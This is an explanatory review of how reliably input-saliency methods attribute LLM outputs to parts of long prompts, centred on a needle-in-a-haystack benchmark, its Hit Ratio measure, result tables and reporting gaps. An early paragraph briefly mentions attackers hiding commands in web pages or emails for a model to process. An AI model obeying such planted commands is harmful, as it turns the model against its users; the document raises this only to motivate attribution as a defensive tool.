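# How reliable input saliency is for long LLM prompts

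## What input saliency is and what makes a score correct

Input saliency, or input attribution, is a group of techniques that score each part of a prompt for how much it contributed to a given output of a large language model (LLM). Each scored part, called an attribution unit, can be a token, a sentence or a whole passage. Researchers usually display the scores as a heat map, with darker shading on higher-scoring parts. Feature attribution, salience and highlight explanation are other names for much the same thing.

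Developers use the maps for debugging. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, gives the example of a model that continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". A high score on "cabinets" suggests that the model matched the verb to the nearer noun, which gives the developer a place to start. Readers can use the scores to check sources. As Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) note in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, high-scoring sentences of a supplied document work as citations for the model's answer, which helps most when the document is too long to read in full. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues used scores to find the words in a prompt that set off toxic output, and blanked them out. The same procedure could in principle find a command that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email for the model to process. If the map points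 to the wrong passage, the command stays in the prompt, and the user cannot see the mistake from the map alone.

### Tokens, probabilities and attention weights

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. In Zhang and colleagues' prompts, "password" is one token, while the invented place name "Hagazin" is four ("H", "ag", "az", "in"). The model replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training. Its layers use the embeddings to compute a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A final step converts the logits into probabilities, written p(y | x), the probability that token y follows prompt x. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

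Attention is the operation by which one position in the text takes in information from others. Position i has a query vector q, every position j up to i has a key vector k, and the attention weight of j for i is

a(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors and the sum runs over all positions that i can draw on. The division makes the weights add up to 1, so extra weight on one token comes at the expense of the others. A model performs the operation many times in parallel, in units that researchers call heads, and repeats it in every layer. After a few layers the vector at a given position no longer represents its own token alone, because it has absorbed parts of its neighbours.

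Given a prompt of N units and one output token y, a saliency method returns N numbers. The i-th number should express how much unit i contributed to the model's producing y. The choice of y matters because the first word of a reply may depend on quite different parts of the prompt than the last word does.

### A correct map and an incorrect one

Suppose the prompt is "The password is Yin. The ferry leaves at noon and the sea is calm. What is the password?" and the model answers "Yin". The table gives two possible maps for that answer, with invented numbers that add up to 100.

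| Part of the prompt | Correct map | Incorrect map |
|---|---|---|
| "The password is" | 15 | 9 |
| "Yin" | 50 | 4 |
| "ferry", "leaves", "noon", "sea", "calm" | 2 | 20 |
| Remaining words of the ferry sentence, and both full stops | 1 | 52 |
| "What is the password?" | 32 | 15 |

The first map is correct because the ferry sentence gets almost none of the score. The question deserves a share because the model would have had no reason to write "Yin" without it. It is less clear how to divide the total between the question and the planted sentence, and several divisions would be acceptable. The second map puts most of its total on small words and punctuation. Zhang and colleagues show a similar pattern in a heat map of a 1,000-token prompt, where much of the score lands on function words and punctuation in the irrelevant text. In an intermediate case, a map could rank "Yin" above every other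 token but still give the ferry sentence the larger total because that sentence has more tokens.

Three families of methods produce saliency maps. Gradient-based methods measure how sensitive the output is to a very small change in a token's embedding. One backward pass gives this sensitivity for every token. Attention-based methods start from the attention weights, assuming that a heavily weighted token supplied information. The model computes these weights anyway, so the methods need little extra computation. They differ mainly in how they combine heads and layers. Perturbation-based methods remove, mask or suppress a unit and measure how far the probability of the output falls. This is the most direct approach, but it usually takes a lot of computation because each altered prompt needs another run of the model.

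The choice of saliency method can reverse the conclusion. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four common methods to the same sentiment classifier and film-review sentence. Gradient size ranked the token "eastwood" highest, two other methods ranked it lowest, and the fourth ranked it in between. A developer who suspected the classifier of reacting to famous names could not have told whether this example supported or contradicted that suspicion.

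### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model arrived at its output. A map that highlights "Yin" is plausible because a person would look there for the password, but that doesn't show that the model relied on it.

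Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers whose maps highlight content words, and they do better at their task, although the scores have nothing to do with the model's computation. Good results with users therefore do not establish faithfulness. Asking people to grade the maps does not establish it either, since anyone who understood how the model reached its answer would not need a map. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human labels of "the important words", because such labels record how a person would solve the task, and a map should also be able to explain a model's mistakes.

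Measurements support this. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) used a dataset of sentence pairs with human highlights to test whether maps whose top fifth of tokens overlapped more with the highlights also did better in a removal test. The correlation was below 0.04 in all three models. With about 400 examples per model, the study could easily have missed a correlation under 0.14, so a weak link remains possible, but a strong one looks unlikely, at least on this dataset.

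### The 2020 argument over attention

Faithfulness was also the standard in an argument about attention weights. Jain and Wallace had reported in 2019 that one can often substitute very different attention weights and get the same prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter had replied that this does not disqualify attention as explanation in general. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought that both sides had passed over a simpler question. If the aim is to learn which input words mattered for a prediction, and the user is a developer who needs a faithful answer, why not use the methods that other researchers had designed for that purpose? Gradient, propagation and occlusion methods typically take in the whole path from the input embeddings to the output. An attention weight describes one point along that path, where the vectors have already mixed.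 Nor did they accept low cost as a defence of attention, because a gradient needs only one backward pass more. (In their vocabulary "saliency" excludes attention weights. Here the word covers all three families.)

The argument is mostly outdated because it concerned small text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the models in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), has 16 layers with 32 query heads each, or 512 sets of weights in total. Cohen-Wang and colleagues agree that a plain average over heads is unreliable, but they found that a weighted average, with weights learned from removal experiments, does about as well as repeating those experiments for every prompt. The alternatives to attention have also lost some of their advantage. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues tested which methods reveal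 the passage a model relied on in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025). Integrated gradients, one of the alternatives Bastings and Filippova had offered, did poorly in most settings, as did raw attention.

### Agreement and validity

It is hard to test directly whether a score "accurately represents how the model arrived at its output". Researchers have used various indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, reduce faithfulness to two conditions. Both refer to a stated set of interventions, such as "mask one token", and a stated tolerance ξ.

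The first condition is agreement. The scores must predict what happens when someone carries out the intervention. If Δ is the observed change in the logit of the output token and Δ̂ is the change that the scores imply, then agreement requires

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

Suppose a map implies that removing the password sentence will lower the logit by 5.5, and the logit actually falls by 6. With a tolerance of 1, the map passes. It fails if it also implies a fall of 4 for the ferry sentence and removing that sentence changes nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a looser test of the same kind, which checks the order of the results but not the amounts. They remove many random selections of units, add up the scores of the units that remain in each altered prompt, and check whether these sums rank the prompts in the same order as the model's actual probabilities.

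The second condition, validity, requires that the model's training covered the kind of altered input that the intervention produces. Otherwise, the probability may fall only because the altered text is unlike the training data, not because something important is missing. On this account, the usual methods violate one condition or the other. A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, but the user wants to know about a whole word or sentence, so agreement is doubtful. Perturbation methods often violate validity by inserting zero vectors or arbitrary masks that were absent from the model's training.

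This definition calls for some caution because it favours models trained with masked tokens throughout over ordinary LLMs, and Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which built such a model, Steerling-8B. For an ordinary LLM, validity is better treated as a matter of degree. Deleting the ferry sentence from the example leaves a normal prompt, but deleting only the word "Yin" leaves "The password is. The ferry leaves at noon", a kind of text that will have been rare in the model's training data.

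Basu and Chakraborty's results support the decision to tie faithfulness to a particular intervention, so that any claim that a method is faithful also specifies how the text was changed. They kept only the tokens that a map ranked highest, deleted or replaced the rest, and counted how often this preserved the prediction better than keeping a random selection of the same size. For attention maps of Llama-3.2 on the sentence-pair task, the figure was 86.4% when they deleted the other tokens but 42.6%, worse than random, when they replaced them with words from other examples. Switching between deletion and replacement changed whether there was positive evidence of faithfulness in five of 28 combinations of model and dataset. None of the inputs was longer than 512 tokens, so the study doesn't show how large the effect is in long prompts.

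### Planted evidence as an answer key

For an ordinary prompt, nobody knows which parts the model really used. One reason is that models can rely on shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues recall sentiment classifiers that largely ignored the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "7 / 10", whereas a human annotator would have marked the adjectives. An LLM may also have learned the answer in training and make little use of the document in the prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes models that still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed from the text. This makes a removal test ambiguous, because the highlighted words may never have mattered, or they may have mattered until they were removed and the model fell back on something else.

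Researchers get around this by planting the evidence themselves. Bastings and colleagues added made-up tokens to a dataset and made those tokens determine the label. They then checked that the model depended on the tokens. It scored at least 99.7% on test examples that contained them, while a twin model that wasn't trained on the planted tokens scored 50%, which is chance. Sun and colleagues adapted passages from existing datasets and kept those that contradict what the model has memorized. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara, so a model that answers "Ankara" must have taken it from the passage.

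Zhang and colleagues hide the password to the imaginary zone of Hagazin in long irrelevant text and confirm that the model answers correctly before computing any scores. The link between the keyword "Yin" and Hagazin is new to the model, which is all the test requires. The paper also describes such keywords as absent from training data, but that can hardly be true of "Yin", which is a single token in the model's vocabulary.

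Such an answer key resembles the human labels that Jacovi and Goldberg rejected, since a person decides in advance what ought to matter. Unlike those labels, it is checked against the model's behaviour, although the checks do not cover everything. Zhang and colleagues assume that the irrelevant text has no causal influence on the answer, but their construction guarantees only that this text does not contain the answer. Adding it may still make the model less sure of "Yin". If deleting the ferry sentence changes the probability of the answer, a faithful map should give that sentence a nonzero score, which the answer key would count as an error.

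## The needle-in-a-haystack test of saliency methods

The original needle-in-a-haystack test measures how well a language model retrieves one planted fact from a long text, varying the text's length and the fact's position. Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of prompt to test saliency methods. They start from prompts that the model answers correctly and measure what share of a method's total saliency score falls on the text that the answer depends on.

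In one version of the original needle-in-a-haystack test, which *Nevermind* (2024) applied to models of various sizes, the needle is a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. It is placed among essays by Paul Graham, and the model passes if it gives that answer when asked. A pass shows that the model found the sentence, but not whether a heat map for the reply would point to it, so saliency methods need a separate test.

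### Building the prompts

Each prompt has four parts. The system prompt tells the model to answer briefly and to keep to the document that follows. Distractor text fills most of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues say they sampled it from sources such as news articles and Wikipedia, although their printed example is an essay about a weekend on an island off the coast of Maine. The needle, "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'", appears somewhere in the distractor text. The prompt ends with a question about the password and the words "Your answer is:", so the next token should be "Yin", which is the output token the saliency methods have to explain.

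The test needs a password that the model cannot know from memory. The passphrase in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) meets this requirement more reliably than "Yin", because it is a new string of five random letters and digits in every prompt. Using such strings would be safer when repeating the saliency test on a newer model, because the sentence about Hagazin has been public since 2025 and may have entered training data.

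Before computing any scores, Zhang and colleagues drop the prompts that the model answers incorrectly. Otherwise, a bad saliency map could just mean that the model had overlooked the needle. But if a model fails more often on long prompts, the long prompts that remain are the ones that were easy for it. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many prompts they started with or how many they dropped. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) applied the same filter to questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where one model had answered 72% correctly and another only 43%. Copying a password is easier, so Zhang and colleagues probably dropped a smaller share, at least among the shorter prompts.

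The relevant text stays the same while the distractor text grows. The main results cover 1,000 to 4,000 tokens for LLaMA-2-7B and 1,000 to 10,000 tokens for two other models. At each length, Zhang and colleagues place the needle at several depths, from 10% to 90%, and average the results. Varying the depth keeps a method from doing well only because it favours the part of the text where the needle is. But averaging hides any difference between depths, so the tables don't show whether a method finds a needle near the question and misses one in the middle.

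### The Hit Ratio

The test's measure is the Hit Ratio, the share of all saliency that falls on the system prompt, the needle and the question. If s_i is the score of token i, and R is the set of tokens in those three parts, then

Hit Ratio = Σ_{i in R} s_i / Σ_{all i} s_i

Zhang and colleagues first scale the scores in each map to sum to one, so that methods with different scales can be compared. They argue that the task requires retrieval but no reasoning, so a correct map should place almost no saliency on the distractor text and have a Hit Ratio close to 1.

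Here is an invented prompt of 200 tokens with two possible maps.

| Part of the prompt | Tokens | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10 | 6 | 30 |
| Needle | 8 | 30 | 0 |
| Question | 12 | 24 | 30 |
| Distractor text | 170 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 150 |

Map A has a Hit Ratio of (6 + 30 + 24) / 150, or 40%. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues include a "naive" method that gives every token the same score. Its Hit Ratio, the chance level, is the number of relevant tokens divided by the total, here 30 / 200, or 15%. Map A is therefore well above chance, although most of its score is on the distractor text.

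Map B also has a Hit Ratio of 40%, even though it gives the needle no saliency. This matters in the real test because the needle is a small part of the text that counts as relevant. The published chance level for LLaMA-2-7B is 7.50% at 1,000 tokens, which implies 75 relevant tokens. In the printed example, the needle has 17 tokens and the question has 19, so about half of the relevant tokens belong to the system prompt. The system prompt may influence the answer somewhat, since it asks for a short reply, but highlighting it doesn't help a user find where the password came from.

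A method that favours the beginning and end of every prompt would thus beat chance without finding anything. Attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights through the layers and appears in one of Zhang and colleagues' figures, may be such a method. Jin and colleagues found that rollout scores depend mostly on position in the models they tested, with earlier tokens scoring higher. The system prompt comes first, so part of rollout's Hit Ratio could come from there. Separate totals for the three relevant parts would show whether this happens, but Zhang and colleagues publish only the sum. A similar measure in *LUCID* (2026), a paper on a new form of attention, avoids the problem by counting only the attention weight on the needle's own tokens.

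Such a test can also be scored by rank. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) had already used needle prompts to check an explanation method. They hid a passkey among repeated noise sentences, at eleven depths and in prompts of three lengths, and checked whether the highest-scoring tokens were at the passkey's position. Their method located the passkey accurately. Scoring by rank and scoring by share can give very different results for the same map. Suppose that each of the 17 needle tokens scores 5 and every other token in a 1,000-token prompt scores 1. The needle has the 17 highest scores, yet with 75 relevant tokens the Hit Ratio is only 13%. This map would be excellent for someone looking for the source of an answer. A low Hit Ratio therefore does not by itself mean that a method failed to find the needle.

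### Results

The table gives the Hit Ratios, in percent, for single-token passwords. TokenSHAP estimates each token's Shapley value, which is the average effect of adding it to subsets of the other tokens. TDD (token distribution dynamics) translates the model's internal vectors into token probabilities and tracks how these change along the prompt. AtMan suppresses the attention to one token at a time, and AT2 is Cohen-Wang and colleagues' weighted average of attention heads.

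| Model and prompt length | Chance | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | TokenSHAP | TDD | AtMan | AT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, 1K | 7.50 | 11.49 | 12.20 | 17.73 | 15.57 | 19.94 | 21.15 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 2K | 3.75 | 8.21 | 4.44 | 14.82 | 10.83 | 16.69 | 18.27 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 3K | 2.50 | 4.44 | 3.49 | 9.91 | 7.29 | 12.67 | 12.28 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 4K | 1.88 | 2.28 | 1.68 | 5.24 | 3.37 | 4.34 | 6.62 |
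| Mistral-7B, 1K | 7.20 | 10.22 | 13.58 | 15.54 | 13.28 | 20.22 | 20.43 |
| Mistral-7B, 3K | 2.40 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 10.27 | 9.23 | 13.33 | 14.41 |
| Mistral-7B, 5K | 1.44 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 6.37 | 5.51 | 7.18 | 10.03 |
| Mistral-7B, 10K | 0.72 | 1.17 | 1.81 | 3.73 | 4.39 | 3.12 | 5.59 |

On Mistral, AT2 does best of the six methods at every length, but it still gives almost 80% of its score to distractor text at 1,000 tokens and 94% at 10,000. Gradient norm gives distractors nearly 99% at 10,000 tokens. (Zhang and colleagues' own method, Attention Bias Optimization, scored higher than all six.) Every method does worse as the prompt grows, but the chance level also falls tenfold between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, so the decline is not entirely due to lost accuracy.

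Zhang and colleagues write that several methods come close to random performance beyond 2,000 tokens. This describes the two gradient methods better than the rest. On LLaMA at 4,000 tokens, gradient norm reaches 2.28% and gradient × input 1.68%, against a chance level of 1.88%, while AT2 still reaches 6.62%. Not all methods collapse at about 1,000 tokens, where they place the start of the drop. AT2 still reaches 18.27% at 2,000 tokens, and AtMan's sharpest fall comes between 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, where it loses two thirds of its Hit Ratio. The LLaMA results stop at 4,000 tokens, presumably because a prompt of that length almost fills LLaMA-2-7B's context window of 4,096 tokens.

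Results are similar for the third model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. From 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, AT2 falls from 21.76% to 4.99%, AtMan from 18.88% to 2.83% and gradient norm from 9.35% to 1.43%, while chance falls from 8.20% to 0.82%. Doubling the model's size evidently did not help. Models of this type usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning may repeat the password. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they suppressed the reasoning. If they did not, the final answer could depend more on the model's own reasoning than on the needle.

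In another version of the test, the password consists of several tokens, and most Hit Ratios are lower. AT2 on Mistral drops by about a third at 1,000 tokens, from 20.43% to 13.39%, and from 5.59% to 3.19% at 10,000. Some results rise, however. AtMan on Mistral goes from 3.12% to 5.41% at 10,000 tokens and overtakes AT2 at every length. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the change as a slight reduction for all methods. The chance levels in the two versions are identical to two decimal places, although a longer password should add relevant tokens, each of which would raise chance by 0.1 percentage points in a 1,000-token prompt. Zhang and colleagues may have shortened something else to compensate, or they may have copied the chance levels from the single-token results.

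In a separate test, irrelevant text drew much of the score even though it was only one passage. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, built 2,000 prompts in which a passage from a story precedes a science passage that contains the answer to a question. They normalized each map to sum to one, then subtracted the score on the story from the score on the key words of the science passage. On all four models, five existing methods, including integrated gradients, attention rollout and a variant of TDD, gave the story a higher score on average than the key words.

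That result agrees with Hit Ratios below 50%, but its size is hard to interpret. The story always comes first, which puts rollout at a disadvantage if it favours early tokens. Pramanik and colleagues report values between 4.25 and 5.10 for their own method. The method's scores cannot be negative, so the difference between two shares of a total of 1 cannot exceed 1. The reported values must therefore be on another scale or contain an error. The model could also have already known many of the science answers, a problem that the invented password avoids.

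### Where the misplaced score goes

Zhang and colleagues used one method, AT2, to make a heat map of a single 1,000-token prompt. Punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of" receive much of the score. The researchers also point to high scores at sentence and paragraph boundaries, and conclude that existing methods fail to distinguish tokens that are prominent in the attention pattern, because of their frequency or position, from tokens that contribute to the answer.

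This is a reasonable hypothesis, but one map is weak evidence for a claim about all the methods. Function words and punctuation make up much of any English text. In the printed prompt, the tokenizer splits the question "But what if the person in the next room snored?" into twelve tokens, seven of which are function words or the question mark. A method that scored every token equally would give these seven more than half of the sentence's score. Showing a real preference would require comparing the average score of a function word with that of a content word in the distractor text, for every method and over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues do not report these averages.

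The explanation also fits AT2 better than gradient norm. AT2 works directly from attention weights, so a token that draws attention for structural reasons can easily get too high a score. Gradient norm does not use the weights as scores, yet it does worse than AT2 at every length, so its errors may have another cause.

Other work supports the idea that attribution methods have biases of their own. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compares the words and positions that different methods favour, and argues that if all the bias came from the model, every method applied to that model would show the same bias. The methods differ, so at least some of them add a bias that the model does not have. A map from AT2 alone cannot separate the method's bias from the model's. If the model does pass information through punctuation marks, a high score on a full stop could be partly correct.

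### Gaps in the reporting

The most serious omission is that Zhang and colleagues do not say how they handled negative scores when they normalized all scores to sum to one. A gradient norm cannot be negative, but gradient × input can be, and so can a Shapley value, since adding a token may make the answer less likely. The choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose the relevant tokens have a total score of +8, one half of the distractor text has +6 and the other half has −4. Dividing by the plain sum gives a Hit Ratio of 8 / 10, or 80%. Setting negative scores to zero gives 8 / 14, or 57%, and using absolute values gives 8 / 18, or 44%.

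This uncertainty can affect comparisons between lengths for the same method, but it affects comparisons between methods more. For the same reason, it is unclear why gradient × input falls 0.2 percentage points below chance on LLaMA at 4,000 tokens. The method might have given relevant tokens negative scores that pulled the total down, or the difference might be noise.

Readers cannot judge the noise in the results from the published tables. In their NeurIPS checklist, Zhang and colleagues state that every result is an average over three independent runs and that they left out error bars to keep the tables readable. They do not explain what changed between runs. Gradient norm gives the same map each time for the same model and prompt, apart from rounding, so repeating it is informative only if the prompts differ. Small gaps, such as AtMan's 12.67% against AT2's 12.28% on LLaMA at 3,000 tokens,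 cannot support a ranking. AT2's lead over the two gradient methods is more secure because it appears in all three models and at every length.

Jin and colleagues give an example of fuller reporting. They used 64 prompts in each of nine test datasets, chose their rule for comparing methods before computing the test results, and calculated 95% confidence intervals by resampling the prompts. They also replaced individual tokens, including filler words, and measured how the output changed, so they did not have to assume that filler has no effect. However, their synthetic prompts had fewer than 300 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about prompts of 10,000 tokens.

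Several smaller inconsistencies make Zhang and colleagues' results harder to reproduce:

- The abstract on the conference's proceedings page gives the number of methods as seven, while the introduction and conclusion of the paper give six. The first figure does plot seven, but the tables omit attention rollout without giving a reason.
- Zhang and colleagues claim that more than half of the score goes to irrelevant text even at the shortest length, which they put at 100 tokens. The figure starts at 500, as does their description of the experiment.
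- The appendix defines gradient norm with the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) and, in the next sentence, with the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values). The two can give different shares.
- The reference for gradient × input is the paper that introduced integrated gradients, although the appendix describes the simpler method. The results are therefore not evidence about integrated gradients.
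- The text puts the strongest existing methods below 5% at the longest lengths, but AT2 reaches 5.59% on Mistral at 10,000 tokens.

None of these changes the broad result that the six methods assign most of their score to distractor text. According to the checklist, the supplementary material includes the code, which should settle most of the technical questions, including how negative scores were handled.

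The experiment is also limited in range. The three models are small and open, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the longest prompts have 10,000 tokens. Retrieval tests now use much longer texts. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), for example, goes up to a million characters, or roughly 250,000 tokens of English. Saliency would be especially useful at such lengths, because no one can check the whole prompt by eye, but the published Hit Ratios do not cover them. As of October 2026, there also seem to be no independent replications or later uses of the test, so the numbers come from one group.

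## How much of the decline with length comes from the measure

Adding irrelevant text to a prompt lowers the Hit Ratio even if the saliency method separates relevant from irrelevant tokens as well as before. Almost every irrelevant token receives some score, so the total score of irrelevant tokens grows with the prompt while the relevant text stays the same. The decline that Zhang and colleagues report therefore combines this dilution with any real loss of accuracy. Their tables contain enough information to estimate each roughly.

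### Dilution

Suppose that a prompt has L tokens, of which k are relevant, and that the average relevant token scores c times as much as the average irrelevant one. The number c is the contrast, and a method that doesn't discriminate at all has a contrast of 1. If the average irrelevant score is the unit, the relevant tokens have a total score of kc and the irrelevant ones a total of L − k, so

Hit Ratio = kc / (kc + L − k)

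In a long prompt, kc is small compared with L, so the Hit Ratio is close to kc / L and roughly halves when the length doubles. With k = 72 relevant tokens, as in the Mistral prompts, and a constant contrast of c = 5, the Hit Ratio is 28% at 1,000 tokens, 16% at 2,000 and 3.5% at 10,000. Keeping it at 28% at 10,000 tokens would require a contrast of about 53.

Some methods, such as the gradient norm, give almost every token a positive score. A gradient norm is never negative, and it is zero only if the output doesn't respond at all to small changes in the token's embedding. Each extra token therefore adds to the distractor total, however little it matters to the answer.

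Solving the equation for the contrast, with H for the Hit Ratio, gives

c = [H / (1 − H)] × [(L − k) / k]

The second factor depends only on the chance level, k / L, which the tables include. For AT2 on Mistral at 10,000 tokens, H is 0.0559 and the chance level is 0.0072, so the contrast is 0.0592 × 137.9, or 8.2.

### Contrast in the published results

Zhang and colleagues do not report contrast. The values below are new arithmetic, based on their Hit Ratios and chance levels for single-token passwords.

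| Model and prompt length | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | TokenSHAP | TDD | AtMan | AT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, 1K | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 2K | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 3K | 1.8 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 4K | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B, 1K | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
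| Mistral-7B, 3K | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Mistral-7B, 5K | 1.7 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-7B, 10K | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 8.2 |

On Mistral, all six methods have a higher contrast at 10,000 tokens than at 1,000. AT2's contrast rises from 3.3 to 8.2 while its Hit Ratio falls from 20.43% to 5.59%. AtMan's contrast reaches 6.3 at 3,000 tokens and then drops to 4.4. Gradient norm stays near 1.5, so it discriminates poorly at every length but does not get noticeably worse. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, all six methods also end with a higher contrast than they began with, and AT2 goes from 3.1 to 6.4.

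If AT2 had kept its initial contrast on Mistral, its Hit Ratio at 10,000 tokens would have been 2.3%. The published figure is more than twice that, so dilution accounts for more than the entire decline.

LLaMA-2 is the exception. Four of the six methods end with lower contrast than they started with, and AT2's contrast rises from 3.3 to 5.7 before falling to 5.5 and then 3.7. Even for those four, dilution alone would have produced 86% to 94% of the total fall in the Hit Ratio. Most of the loss that dilution doesn't explain comes between 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, when every method's contrast drops. AtMan's Hit Ratio falls from 12.67% to 4.34% over that range, and dilution explains only about a third of that fall.

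The model itself may work less well at 4,000 tokens, when its context window is almost full, but the results for multi-token passwords don't fit this explanation. With those passwords, every method's contrast drops earlier, between 2,000 and 3,000 tokens (AT2 goes from 3.7 to 2.3), and the four better methods then hold steady or recover. AtMan's late decline on Mistral also doesn't appear with multi-token passwords. Its contrast instead rises from 2.4 at 1,000 tokens to 7.9 at 10,000. Without error bars, it is hard to tell which of these changes are real.

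All these contrasts are ratios calculated from published Hit Ratios, each of which is a mean over several needle depths and three runs. A contrast calculated from a mean differs from the mean of the contrasts, though probably only slightly. If AT2's 5.59% were the mean of 2% at one depth and 9.18% at another, the average contrast would be 8.4 instead of 8.2. However, the contrasts at the two depths would be 2.8 and 13.9, a difference that can't be seen in the average. The contrast also depends on the rule for normalizing negative scores, which is unreported.

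### Why contrast can rise by itself

The contrast can rise with length even if a method gets no better at finding the needle, because the Hit Ratio and any contrast calculated from it count the system prompt and the question as relevant. Suppose a method always gives 5% of its total score to the first token of the system prompt and divides the rest equally among all tokens, so that it treats the needle exactly like the distractor text. With 72 relevant tokens, its Hit Ratio falls from 11.8% at 1,000 tokens to 5.7% at 10,000, while its contrast rises from 1.7 to 8.3.

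The final figures almost match AT2's, although this imaginary method is useless. It resembles real behaviour in one respect, because the first token in LLMs often receives much attention whatever it is (an "attention sink"). AT2's learned weights could in principle discount the heads with strong sinks, but the published totals don't show how much they do.

The distractor average in the ratio can also change with length. A method might give high scores to the last few distractor tokens before the question and scores near zero to text further away. A longer prompt would then contain more low-scoring text, which would lower the distractor average and raise the contrast.

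Tests on images have a similar weakness. In one common test, a heat map passes if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object the classifier names. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) recall in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that a baseline that always points to the centre of the picture already does well, because photographers tend to put the object there. In a needle prompt, the system prompt and the question also have fixed positions, and only the needle moves.

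So the contrasts don't establish that AT2 improves with length. They do show that the fall in its Hit Ratio isn't evidence that it gets worse, because the Hit Ratio of a method with constant accuracy would have fallen further. Determining whether AT2 improves, stays the same or gets worse would require separate scores for the needle.

### Shares and ranks

Arras and colleagues proposed two measures for comparing an image heat map with a known answer. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total score that falls on the correct pixels, which is the same as the Hit Ratio. Relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the K highest-scoring pixels that are correct, where K is the number of correct pixels. Small background scores add up and lower mass accuracy, but they don't affect rank accuracy as long as they stay below the scores of the correct pixels.

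This difference matters in long prompts. Suppose the distractor tokens' scores are absolute values of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Their average is about 0.8σ, so their total grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The largest of L Gaussian draws is only about σ√(2 ln L), which is 3.7σ at 1,000 tokens and 4.3σ at 10,000. (Taking absolute values adds a little less than 0.2σ to each.) If a prompt contains only distractor text and a 17-token needle whose tokens each score 6σ, the needle's share of the total score drops from 11.5% at 1,000 tokens to 1.3% at 10,000. At both lengths, the needle's tokens will still almost always be the 17 highest-scoring ones.

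Ranks resist dilution only if few distractor tokens have extreme scores. This is probably not true of real prompts, especially if punctuation and function words score highly, because they occur throughout the text. If one distractor token in 200 outscores the needle, five do in a 1,000-token prompt and fifty do in a 10,000-token prompt. The needle's rank then worsens with length even though the method works as before.

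Shares of the total score can overstate how well a method works. *Restricting the Flow*, a 2020 paper on attribution for image classifiers, compared methods by the fraction of the n highest-scoring pixels that lay inside an object's bounding box, where n is the number of pixels in the box. The paper's own method beat every alternative by at least 0.152 on this measure, which runs from 0 to 1. When methods were compared by the share of the total score inside the box, plain gradient maps came first for one of the two classifiers, because a few pixels with extreme scores dominated the sum. The paper rejected the share for this reason. That decision favoured its own method, but the objection is sound, and it applies equally to a prompt in which one token of the question has an enormous score.

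### Removing the lowest-scoring tokens

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that depends only on the order of the scores. They used 2WikiMQA, a task in the LongBench collection whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They deleted the lowest-scoring tokens of each prompt and checked whether the model could still answer. The table gives Qwen3-14B's accuracy in percent.

| Method | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed | 97% removed |
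|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (equal scores) | 59.0 | 45.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TDD | 78.4 | 77.3 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Gradient norm | 80.5 | 79.6 | 41.0 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Gradient × input | 80.2 | 79.3 | 41.2 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
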